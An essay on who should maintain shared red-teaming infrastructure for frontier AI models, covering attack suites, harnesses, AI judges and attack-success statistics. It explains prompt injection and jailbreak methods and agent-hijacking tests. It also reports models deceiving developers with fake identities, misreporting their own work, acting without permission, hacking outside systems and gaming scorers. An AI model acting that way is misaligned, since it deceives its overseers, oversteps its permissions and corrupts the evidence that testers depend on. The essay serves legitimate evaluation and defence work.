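# Who should maintain shared adversarial testing infrastructure for frontier AI models

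## What a shared attack suite contains and what maintaining it involves

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI model, with permission, to find out how it fails. The main targets are frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A group that carries out these attacks is called a red team. AI companies run their own red teams before a release, and government institutes, universities and security firms attack the same models from outside. Much of this work uses a shared attack suite and the software that runs it. The suite is a maintained collection of adversarial inputs, scenarios and attack programs, with rules for scoring the results. Its custodian decides what goes into it, who may use it, when to change it and what to publish. There is no agreement on who the custodian should be.

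The name "red team" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. AI red teaming is a young practice. In 2023 Anthropic called it "more art than science" in *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. Anthropic also argued that comparing models would take a repeatable process.

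### How an attack differs from an exam question

An ordinary capability benchmark has fixed questions with known answers, and the score shows how often the model gets them right. An adversarial test checks whether an opponent who keeps looking for a way round the defences can get the model to do things it should not.

A model that withstands 95% of the attacks in a suite may still fall to the next one somebody invents, so a high score is less conclusive than it would be on a set of algebra problems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University said in 2025, after a workshop on AI testing, that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Attacks also stop being useful quickly, because a developer who has seen one can train the model to resist it. Attacks don't come with an answer key either, so somebody has to judge whether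 each reply counts as a failure.

Official guidance has mostly dealt with benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing bodies, excluded red-team testing from the scope of its best-practice document. Even for benchmarks, the methods are unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

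### One test case from start to finish

Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for an attack that hides an instruction in material an AI system will process. In an invented, harmless example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page about garden flowers, and someone has planted a sentence in the page that tells any AI reading it to end its summary with the word "marigold". If the summary ends in "marigold", the attack has worked, because the user never asked for that. In a serious version, the hidden sentence would tell the assistant to forward private mail.

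A shared suite includes a collection of attacks, each with its own entry. For a prompt injection hidden in a web page, the entry holds the page, the user's request, the planted sentence and the condition for success. It also needs bookkeeping details such as an identifier, a date, the contributor's name and the models on which the attack has worked. Real collections are large and selective. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan built a prompt-injection suite from attacks submitted to its public competitions. It removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that worked across several models, spread over 37 scenarios. Gray Swan's partners were model developers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

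A shared suite also contains a harness, the software that sends the attacks to a model and records what comes back. The UK AI Security Institute publishes a widely known one called Inspect. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a "solver" that produces an answer for each item, and a "scorer" that evaluates that answer. The flower page would be in the dataset, the solver would pass it to the model and collect the summary, and the scorer would check the summary for the word. The harness also sets how many attempts to make, how much randomness to allow in the replies, and whether the model may reason before it answers.

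The harness needs a connection to the target model, usually an API, which is an online interface that lets the tester send and receive text but not see the model's inner workings. Whether this access is enough is disputed. The connection also determines whether the tester is testing the bare model or the model with the safeguards used in deployment (refusal training, filters and monitoring). In one of Gray Swan's coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a filter for cybersecurity content rerouted requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, and none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. A tester who recorded only the name on the API would have wrongly attributed the successes to Fable 5.1, though a real user would have been rerouted in the same way.

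Then a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The simplest judge for the flower page is a rule that counts a success if the summary's last word is "marigold". But a summary of a page about flowers may end with that word even if the attack failed, and the rule will miss a model that obeys the planted sentence and then adds a polite closing line. A person would get both cases right but cannot read a million replies, so testers often give the job to a second AI model.

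The model that judges the replies needs checking too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four published AI judges against 6,642 human-labelled replies from four openly downloadable models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their errors most inflated the measured success of attacks that generate a great many replies, since each extra reply is another chance of a false alarm. However, people labelled only replies that an automated judge had already marked as successes, so the sample leaves out the many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The study is therefore a strong reason to recheck recorded successes, but weaker evidence of how accurate judges are across all replies.

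The verdict goes into a results archive, along with the full input, the reply and the versions of everything involved. If someone later finds that the "marigold" rule miscounted, they can rescore the stored summaries without running the test again. Few published studies allow this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that papers often omit the success-rate calculation from the accompanying code, and that errors often can't be corrected afterwards unless the experimenters logged detailed data.

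Finally, the custodian may keep a held-out set, a part of the suite kept secret so that developers cannot train against it. It could publish the flower page and hold back twenty similar pages with different words in different places. A model that resists "marigold" but fails on the hidden variants has probably learned the example but still has the weakness. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that already applies this idea to ordinary benchmarks by testing models on data they have not seen.

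### Attack success rate

The usual summary of the results is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts or the share of targeted behaviours for which the judge records a success. Treating these two quantities as the same causes much confusion.

Suppose each attempt with the flower page succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who tries five times fails every time with probability 0.9^5, about 59%, and so has about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. With twenty attempts against the same unchanged model, the chance is 88%. In general, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance per attempt.

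Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an older study in which a new attack method scored 89% against the language model Llama 2 and a rival method scored 31%. The study counted the new method as successful if the best of 392 replies passed the judge, but it gave the rival only one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not establish which method was better.

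A reader also cannot use the formula alone to convert one figure into the other, because some attempts are more likely to succeed than others. Imagine that half the pages in a collection work 20% of the time and the other half never work. The average per attempt is still 10%, but five attempts per page now break about 34% of pages instead of 41%, and no number of attempts can break more than 50%. Measured success rates also rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an earlier Anthropic model as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. The formula would predict 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. In the coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and with 200 attempts per scenario the attacker broke 31 of 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same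 independent chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 40.

The judge's errors also distort the measured attack success rate. The expected measured rate is the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus the share of attacks that fail times the judge's false alarm rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it catches 90% of successes on the first model with a 30% false alarm rate, it reports a 60% success rate. If it catches 76% on the second with a 16% false alarm rate, it reports 46%, which makes the second model look safer even though both are equally vulnerable.

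Success rates also depend on the strength of the attacker. Gray Swan replaced its automated coding attacker with one it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The share of successful attempts against Claude Opus 5, with reasoning switched on, rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. A success rate therefore means little unless readers know which attacks and versions were used, how many attempts were made, what settings and safeguards were in place, which judge scored the results, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. Two organizations that want comparable numbers have to agree on all of this beforehand.

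### The custodian's duties

Keeping a suite usable takes continuing work, and it falls into seven duties.

1. The custodian admits and retires attacks. Admission needs scrutiny: Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a published collection listed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule. Retirement matters because suites wear out. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company explained that it had dropped an older attack benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases.
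2. It checks the judge against human verdicts, separately for each target model and each attack method, since the error rates differ between them.
3. It repairs the software. The change log that the UK AI Security Institute keeps for Inspect includes a fix for a fault that let an AI agent's commands bypass the recording of the transcript. In an adversarial test, that is the evidence going missing.
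4. It controls access, both to the attacks and to the code. *Inspect Evals*, a library of tests for Inspect, takes code changes only from pre-approved contributors and asks everyone else to report faults with logs that demonstrate them.
5. It records versions. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.2% of single attempts on Gray Swan's prompt-injection suite and to 2.0% within fifteen. In September Anthropic gave 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model. By then the suite had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and the test ran with Anthropic's filters switched on, so the two pairs of figures say nothing about whether the model got worse.
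6. It tells developers about the flaws it finds. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone must then track each flaw, see it fixed and verify that the fix has not created a new problem.
7. It publishes results, which includes deciding what to leave out. Anthropic reports scores on the Gray Swan suite only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because attackers tailor their submissions to the models in front of them.

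No single body has to do all seven. UK AISI maintains Inspect, but the test catalogue on its Inspect site links to evaluations that other organisations host. For the prompt-injection suite, competitors supply the attacks, Gray Swan runs the tests, two governments and several developers helped build the suite, and Anthropic publishes the scores for its own models.

Dividing the work between organizations can let errors go unnoticed. Anthropic changed a default in its API so that its newer models reasoned before answering unless the tester turned this off. Gray Swan's coding and computer-use runs labelled "without thinking" therefore used thinking, and Anthropic published the mislabelled results in its system cards until Gray Swan noticed. It can also become unclear who did what. Anthropic wrote in its July card that "we selected" the attacks, but in its September card it credited Gray Swan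 with the selection.

### How scattered the tools are

Most of these duties currently have no settled owner. A researcher at CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related evaluation tools. Eighteen could run tests directly against a target model, and five could only assist testers, for instance by generating prompts. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, come with a ready-made set of attacks and little room to change it. Others, such as Inspect, are frameworks that require the red team to supply its own attacks and write its own code. More than half used AI models as judges. None explicitly provided for human scoring, and the researcher found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were. Many of the ready-made sets had no active developer to add new attacks. The researcher found the tools through contacts in the red-teaming community, so the survey is not exhaustive, but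 tools that people in the field recommend are, if anything, likely to be better maintained than the rest.

Universities and nonprofits, the AI companies, government institutes, or independent auditors could maintain the suite, or a joint body could divide the duties among several of them. The dispute over who should do it is about independence from the companies being tested, access to the model, the ability to repeat a test later, and how much of the suite to keep secret.

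## The case for universities and nonprofit open-source projects

A university group or a nonprofit has no model to sell, so it gains nothing when one company's model scores better than another's. It also usually publishes its code and test cases, so anyone who doubts a result can read the scoring rule, rerun the test and check for scoring errors. The same software works on every developer's models, so a tester can compare them using the same number of attempts, judge and settings. Attack success rates can change by tens of percentage points with a different attacker or number of attempts, so it matters who makes those choices.

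In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same tests on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks their safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. If one of the four developers had published that ranking, the other three would have had good reason to dispute it.

That argument is about who should run the tests. It doesn't show that universities and nonprofits can keep a test suite working for years, and their record of doing so is mixed.

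### The academic suites of 2024

Before 2024, researchers who invented a new attack mostly chose their own targets and scoring methods. In February 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released *HarmBench*, which set a common procedure for evaluating automated attacks. *HarmBench* compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

*JailbreakBench* followed the same year. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. *JailbreakBench* criticised existing papers for computing success rates in incompatible ways, withholding their prompts or code, or relying on company APIs that kept changing. It standardised the 100 behaviours that attackers try to elicit, the instructions the model receives, the message format and the scoring functions, and it put the results on a public leaderboard. To appear on the leaderboard, researchers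 must submit their adversarial prompts so that others can rerun them.

AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, tests AI agents, which use tools such as email or a bank account, rather than chat models. It simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a Slack channel and a bank. A tester gives the agent an ordinary job, such as paying a bill, and plants a prompt injection containing an attacker's task in data the agent will read. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* has 96 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker's tasks across the four settings. It reports how often the agent does its job with no attack present, how often it still does its job under attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's task. The first two figures matter because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect security score. AgentDojo also avoids much of the trouble with AI judges because its scoring code checks the state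 of the simulated world afterwards, such as whether money has left the account.

These were good designs, but upkeep has been patchy. In May 2026 SourcePulse's *HarmBench by centerforaisafety*, an automated summary of the code repository, dated the last change to a year earlier and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "inactive". *Expanding HarmBench*, by researchers who wanted to extend the suite, reported that its makers planned no follow-up but approved of the researchers' doing so. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of jailbreakbench* dates the early versions of JailbreakBench, which one contributor's account published, to about the middle of 2024. This is normal for research software, but it means the project depends heavily on someone who will probably finish a degree or change jobs.

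Without maintenance, an attack suite goes out of date faster than a maths test. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing gap between the attacks in a frozen benchmark and those that researchers publish after its release. It cites one collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024. If a suite gets no new attacks for a year or two, a good score may show only that the developer has trained against the old ones.

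AgentDojo fared better, partly because a government needed it. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, wanted to measure how easily an attacker could take over an agent, and chose AgentDojo as a leading open framework. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its staff first had to spend "several days" fixing bugs in the standard scenarios, making the software run tests in parallel, connecting it to Inspect and adding more dangerous tasks for the attacker, such as running a program from an untrusted address. US AISI's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the catalogue entry for the modified copy, adds that the staff removed some low-quality tasks and that most of the bug fixes have since been added to the ETH Zurich original.

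Critics of academic custody can fairly point out that CAISI, a government body, had to fix a research group's tool, AgentDojo, before using it. But the repair took days and needed nobody's permission, and AgentDojo's other users got most of the fixes for free. CAISI could not have repaired a company's private suite this way or shared the fixes.

CAISI and UK AISI red teamers also wrote new attacks against the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random subset of the workspace tasks, and then tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack that came with AgentDojo. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the red team had not used while writing them. The model is long out of date, but the result shows how far a suite can understate a weakness when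 nobody adapts its attacks to the target. The public version includes the government's bug fixes and some of its new tasks, but the improved attacks are not publicly available, according to the Inspect Evals page.

### Inspect and Inspect Evals

The best-known open testing software today, Inspect, came from a government body rather than a university. UK AISI built it for its own work and released it under an open licence on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as the first such platform from a state-backed body to go into wider use. By UK AISI's count, more than 240 people have since contributed to the code.

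Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. It switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains that teams were solving the same problems in parallel and that moving a test into a partner's framework had been "quite painful". An evaluator's decision to replace its own working software is stronger evidence for a shared tool than endorsements are.

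Inspect provides the software for running tests, and the tests come from Inspect Evals, a separate library that began as a set of examples in May 2024. UK AISI formally launched the library that November with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* lists coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and safeguards among its subjects. Most of the library consists of ordinary benchmarks, but it also includes AgentDojo and other adversarial tests, which take much the same work to maintain.

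Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe eight months of that work in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. After somebody publishes a benchmark with a paper and research code, which is often buggy, a volunteer rewrites the benchmark for Inspect. Arcadia Impact periodically ran five-week cohorts for this, with one project manager to five or ten engineers, and volunteers checked each other's work in pairs. The new version has to reproduce the paper's scores to within 5%. Often it doesn't, because the paper left out a setting such as how much randomness the model was allowed, and somebody has to find the cause.

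Money limits how thoroughly contributors can check. They run the whole test where they can, but often they run only a random sample, capped at $100 or at 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues admit that this can miss rare cases. That is a weakness for adversarial tests, because a fault that affects 1% of cases has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 50.

AgentDojo shows how far a port's results can drift from the original's. On the original leaderboard, the standard attack succeeded 47.69% of the time against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In the Inspect Evals version, it succeeded 31.4% of the time, with an error margin of 1.5 points. The rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close, at 7.31% in the original and 8.5% in the port. GPT-4o therefore appears about six and a half times as easy to hijack as Claude in the original, but less than four times as easy in the port.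 The port runs every task at one fixed version and lets Inspect handle the agent's use of tools, and either change might explain the gap. Both sets of figures and the code are public, so anyone can at least investigate the difference.

By September 2025 the library held more than 90 evaluations. Its users included UK AISI, CAISI, the think tank RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. CAISI had based its own version of one cybersecurity test on the one in Inspect Evals. That autumn Arcadia Impact, which had maintained the library under contract to UK AISI since January, appealed publicly for money.

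Arcadia Impact had asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of 3.0 full-time posts, up from 1.5. Staffing instead fell to 1.2, because UK AISI's budget was tight and the new contract, worth £53,000 for September to November, had to absorb 20% value-added tax. Arcadia Impact estimated that it had, at best, two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer bug reports and proposed changes on time. It asked for another $50,000, which would bring the three-month budget to £90,000 and pay for about three posts.

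Small donors on Manifund, a site for funding projects of this kind, closed the gap. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and the AI researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both said that a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the project worth "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Two governments' testers depended on the software, so it is odd that it needed small donations to get through November.

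The appeal also explains what goes wrong without upkeep. Evaluations rely on other people's software, and some stopped working when Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, moved its library to version 4.0.0. Other changes altered how tests behaved without anyone noticing. Users also found misconfigured tools and models that had found a way to score without doing the task. Misconfigured tools are especially misleading in a security test. If the agent's email tool is broken, the agent cannot forward the private mail, so the scorer records a failed attack and the model looks safe. Users who had learned not to trust the implementations ran their own checks, duplicating one another's work.

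Extra staff for one autumn did not solve the maintenance problem. On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting new test code. It had grown past 120 evaluations, and its *About the Register* explains that keeping them all compatible in a single package "was not sustainable". New tests now stay in their authors' own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register. Authors must meet four technical conditions, such as fixing the versions of any outside files, but most quality checks now only inform users and don't block submissions. The new arrangement stops one test from breaking another, but it returns responsibility for repairs to the original authors. The library had grown up because those authors often did not make repairs.

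The project has also changed hands. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the release of 23 November 2026, lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer. The library is still getting updates, but the page lists no funder. The UK contract and the donations in the 2025 appeal covered the period to the end of that November, so a company or government that wanted to rely on the library today would need to ask who has been paying for it since.

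### Promptfoo, Petri and Metasploit

Two attack tools changed owners in the spring of 2026, in opposite directions. Ian Webster started Promptfoo as a side project while he was an engineer at the chat company Discord. The tool sends attacks to a company's AI application, records which ones work and refines them. By early 2026 the company behind it had 23 employees and had raised about $23.4 million from investors. On 9 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents in business.

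OpenAI pledged to keep Promptfoo open source under its existing licence. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, added in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it would continue to support models from many providers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* called the licence pledge "the line to watch" and noted that, according to Promptfoo, teams at Anthropic and Google use the tool.

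The licence lets anyone take the published code and develop it without OpenAI, but it gives outsiders no say over what the paid staff do next. OpenAI can decide which new attacks go into the free version and which go only into Frontier, and how soon the tool supports a rival's latest model. It could keep its licence pledge and still let the open version fall behind. A group that copied the code would then have to find its own engineers, the same problem Inspect Evals had in 2025.

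Anthropic donated Petri, its tool for testing AI models, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs on 7 May 2026 (Ding, 2026, *Anthropic Donates AI Alignment Tool Petri 3.0 to Meridian Labs*). Petri, launched in October 2025, uses one AI model to play out a scenario with the model under test and a second to score the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic said that the nonprofit's ownership would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would regard its results as neutral.

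Anthropic's transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs is unusually good support for the nonprofit case, since the company had control and gave it up. The move is also good publicity for Anthropic, and the announcement leaves out information an outsider would need to judge Meridian's independence. It describes Meridian as an AI evaluation nonprofit but doesn't name its funders or board, or explain how it will decide on changes to Petri. Anthropic compared the move to its gift of another piece of software to the Linux Foundation, which has published bylaws and a large membership. Without similar rules, Meridian's independence depends mostly on the good faith of the people who work there.

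A good part of the field's open testing software seems to depend on a small group of people. Anthropic lists Inspect among the tools at Meridian Labs, and *JJ Allaire*, a profile on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists Inspect, Inspect Evals and the Petri packages under one maintainer's account, though others may have the same publishing rights. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library can become a single point of failure and spread its errors to everyone who uses it.

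An older example of a company buying an open attack tool comes from computer security. H. D. Moore started Metasploit, a framework of ready-made software exploits, in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009. Rapid7 kept the framework open and sold a paid edition built on it, and outsiders continued to contribute. If anything, owning the tool gave Rapid7 a commercial reason to pay for dull maintenance work.

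However, OpenAI makes models that Promptfoo attacks, whereas Rapid7 did not make the operating systems and servers that Metasploit breaks into. Microsoft buying Metasploit would have been a closer parallel. So the precedent is reassuring about a security firm as owner, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI developer.

### Whether steady funding would be enough

The main objection to academic and nonprofit custody is that researchers can get a paper, citations and perhaps a job from building a new benchmark, but very little from repairing last year's. Arcadia Impact made the same complaint, saying that the original authors have too little incentive to do slow quality checks, let alone adapt their code to high-stakes testing before a model's release.

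People willing to work for little or no pay fill some of the gap, but a field cannot plan on finding many like Anthony Duong, a software engineer who got two grants of $10,000 to work on Inspect. In *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect*, he reported 56 accepted changes over seven months and said he had worked the last five months unpaid while he looked for longer-term funding. He estimated that he was giving up an industry salary of about $15,000 a month. Meridian Labs built two of its own packages on his code.

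Defenders reply that this is a funding problem that steady money would solve. The sums are certainly small. Arcadia Impact's full budget of £90,000 for three months comes to £360,000 a year to maintain more than 90 evaluations that two governments used. Investors had put many times that into Promptfoo. Other shared infrastructure also depends on modest grants. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money, gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, whose format for recording test results CAISI has adopted.

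With an assured budget, a nonprofit could hire people specifically to do maintenance. The academic reward system would then matter much less, and universities wouldn't need to change how they promote people. A funder could also hold the maintainers to a specific response time, since Arcadia Impact had already promised a first response to proposed code changes and bug reports within three days. This part of the reply seems largely right.

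The case for universities and nonprofits is less convincing when it comes to developing new attacks. An engineer can keep an old attack running against new models for years, but finding the attack that raises the success rate from 11% to 81% takes skilled red teamers with time to study the target. They cost more than maintainers, and they have to start again with each new model. Money also would not settle the conflict between careful checking and easy contribution that led Inspect Evals to set up its register, though more reviewers would ease it. The openness that makes these projects trustworthy also makes it harder to keep a held-out test set private. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to run tests on private data without the risk of leaking it, and called for a trusted central protocol.

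On this evidence, a well-funded nonprofit is a strong candidate to maintain the harness, the scoring code and the published attacks. Its case for maintaining the newest attacks is weaker, and depends on whether it can also pay for a red team and keep some of its work secret. A three-month contract supplemented by donations was not a fair test of either ability.

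## The case for the AI companies' own red teams

The AI companies already have money for skilled red teams and a private place to keep new attacks, both of which nonprofit maintainers struggle to get. They also build the models, so they can attack a model before anyone outside has seen it and change it when an attack works.

### What an internal red team can do

Internal testing can begin before anyone uses the model. Before OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra widely available to its own staff as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it does what people want and stays within its instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, also describes an initial period of restricted use. Outside testers without a special arrangement have to wait until a model is released.

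An internal team can also test each defence separately. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without its production filters, so the filters could not hide weaknesses in the model. OpenAI also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, when looking for misbehaviour in coding work. An outsider who sends text through an API may see only that an attack failed, without knowing which defence stopped it.

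The companies also have their users' conversations. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from difficult exchanges in which earlier models had answered badly, and few universities could collect anything similar.

AI companies also have more computing power for testing than volunteers do. For GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. That is about 80 GPUs running nonstop for a year. Volunteers on Inspect Evals often had to keep the cost of a check under $100.

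Even that search did not find every attack. According to a summary of the GPT-5.6 card by the security company Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added defences against them before release. UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar attacks. OpenAI's advantage in computing power therefore did not make outside testers redundant, but its control of the model mattered because UK AISI could not have fixed the vulnerabilities itself.

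### How test results reach a release decision

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows the usual route from test to launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company may not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it also needs such safeguards during development.

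So OpenAI first had to measure what Astra could do. The model scored 100% on a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts direct the model in attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

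After that result, the red team now had to find out whether the safeguards could stop a criminal from using those abilities, and whether the model might misuse them on its own. OpenAI had reason to take the second danger seriously because its agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test earlier that summer. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's red team tested Astra with a fixed set of prompts written by AI attackers, half of them from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. It also used attackers that read each reply and adjusted their next message. In that test, Astra got credit only if it withstood every attempt in a series. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old weaknesses had not returned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the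 company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

The findings went into an internal Safeguards Report, and the system card contains only a public summary. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, used the report to make a recommendation. The company's leadership could accept or reject it, and a board committee oversaw the decision. The leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch but initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

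A successful attack can therefore delay a launch or limit what the public gets. But everyone from the advisory group to the board sits inside OpenAI, and outside testers can only supply evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

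### Which results outsiders can check

The Astra card mixes results from outside companies with results that only OpenAI could have produced.

| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Who ran the test | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% estimated success rate for prompt injections, with 15 attempts per scenario | Gray Swan | Gray Swan can repeat the test while the same model remains available |
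| 86 of 226 hacking challenges solved | Irregular, a security company | Irregular can repeat it if OpenAI gives it the same access |
| 99.79% of hidden prompt injections resisted | OpenAI, with its own AI attacker | Very little, since the attacker is private |
| No attacks on decoy targets planted in a hacking test | OpenAI | Someone could build a similar test, but could not confirm the same result |
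| About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work | OpenAI, using its own staff's tasks | Very little, since the tasks are private |

Gray Swan's tests for OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly comparable. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks for OpenAI and almost the same number for Anthropic's September card, where the corresponding figure for Claude Opus 5 was 4.8%. These results don't establish that Claude is better defended than Astra, because the two collections of attacks differ slightly and the companies may have switched on different kinds of safeguards.

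The internal comparisons need more caution. OpenAI's AI attackers wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to look weak on it, as the company acknowledges in the card. If the 91.5% and 59% figures come from attacks chosen in the same way, they overstate how much Astra improved against attacks in general.

The reported rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoy targets in testing varies between documents. The card gives 55.4%, and *Path to Astra*, published two days earlier, gives 56%. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. Different settings might explain the gap.

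In late September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a publicly available health benchmark because it had set up the original run incorrectly. Outsiders could have caught that mistake, but the public depends on OpenAI to notice mistakes in tests built on private data.

Once a model is public, outsiders can also try tests that the company didn't think of. OpenAI's card described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes examples that include creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour elsewhere might differ. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests were different,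 but a reader who had only the company's card would have formed too favourable a view of the model.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that internal tests can stop a launch came on the same day, when OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two ways. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

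METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features of the companies' policies. Abandoning a release is much rarer, and this one hurt the company. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to call the decision a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A company that ran safety tests only for show would probably have released the model.

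Still, outsiders have to take most of this account on trust. To judge the decision, they would need to know how far the scores fell, where the pass mark was, whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results, and whether any earlier model had scored as badly and been released anyway. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, independent researchers can't run their own tests on it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later with the next version. Researchers can test that model for deception, but they can't independently measure how much it improved on the one OpenAI withheld.

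The tests that stopped the launch measured the model's honesty and restraint, not its resistance to attackers, so the case supports internal safety testing in general more than it supports company control of attack suites.

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but that a private company should not be making it. A rival with more to gain from a launch, or OpenAI itself in a worse financial year, might decide differently on the same evidence. The shelving doesn't resolve that objection, because it is only evidence that one company held back once.

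### What the industry would give outsiders to do

The companies do not claim that they can do all the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*, published on 4 August 2025, sets out three functions for outside testers.

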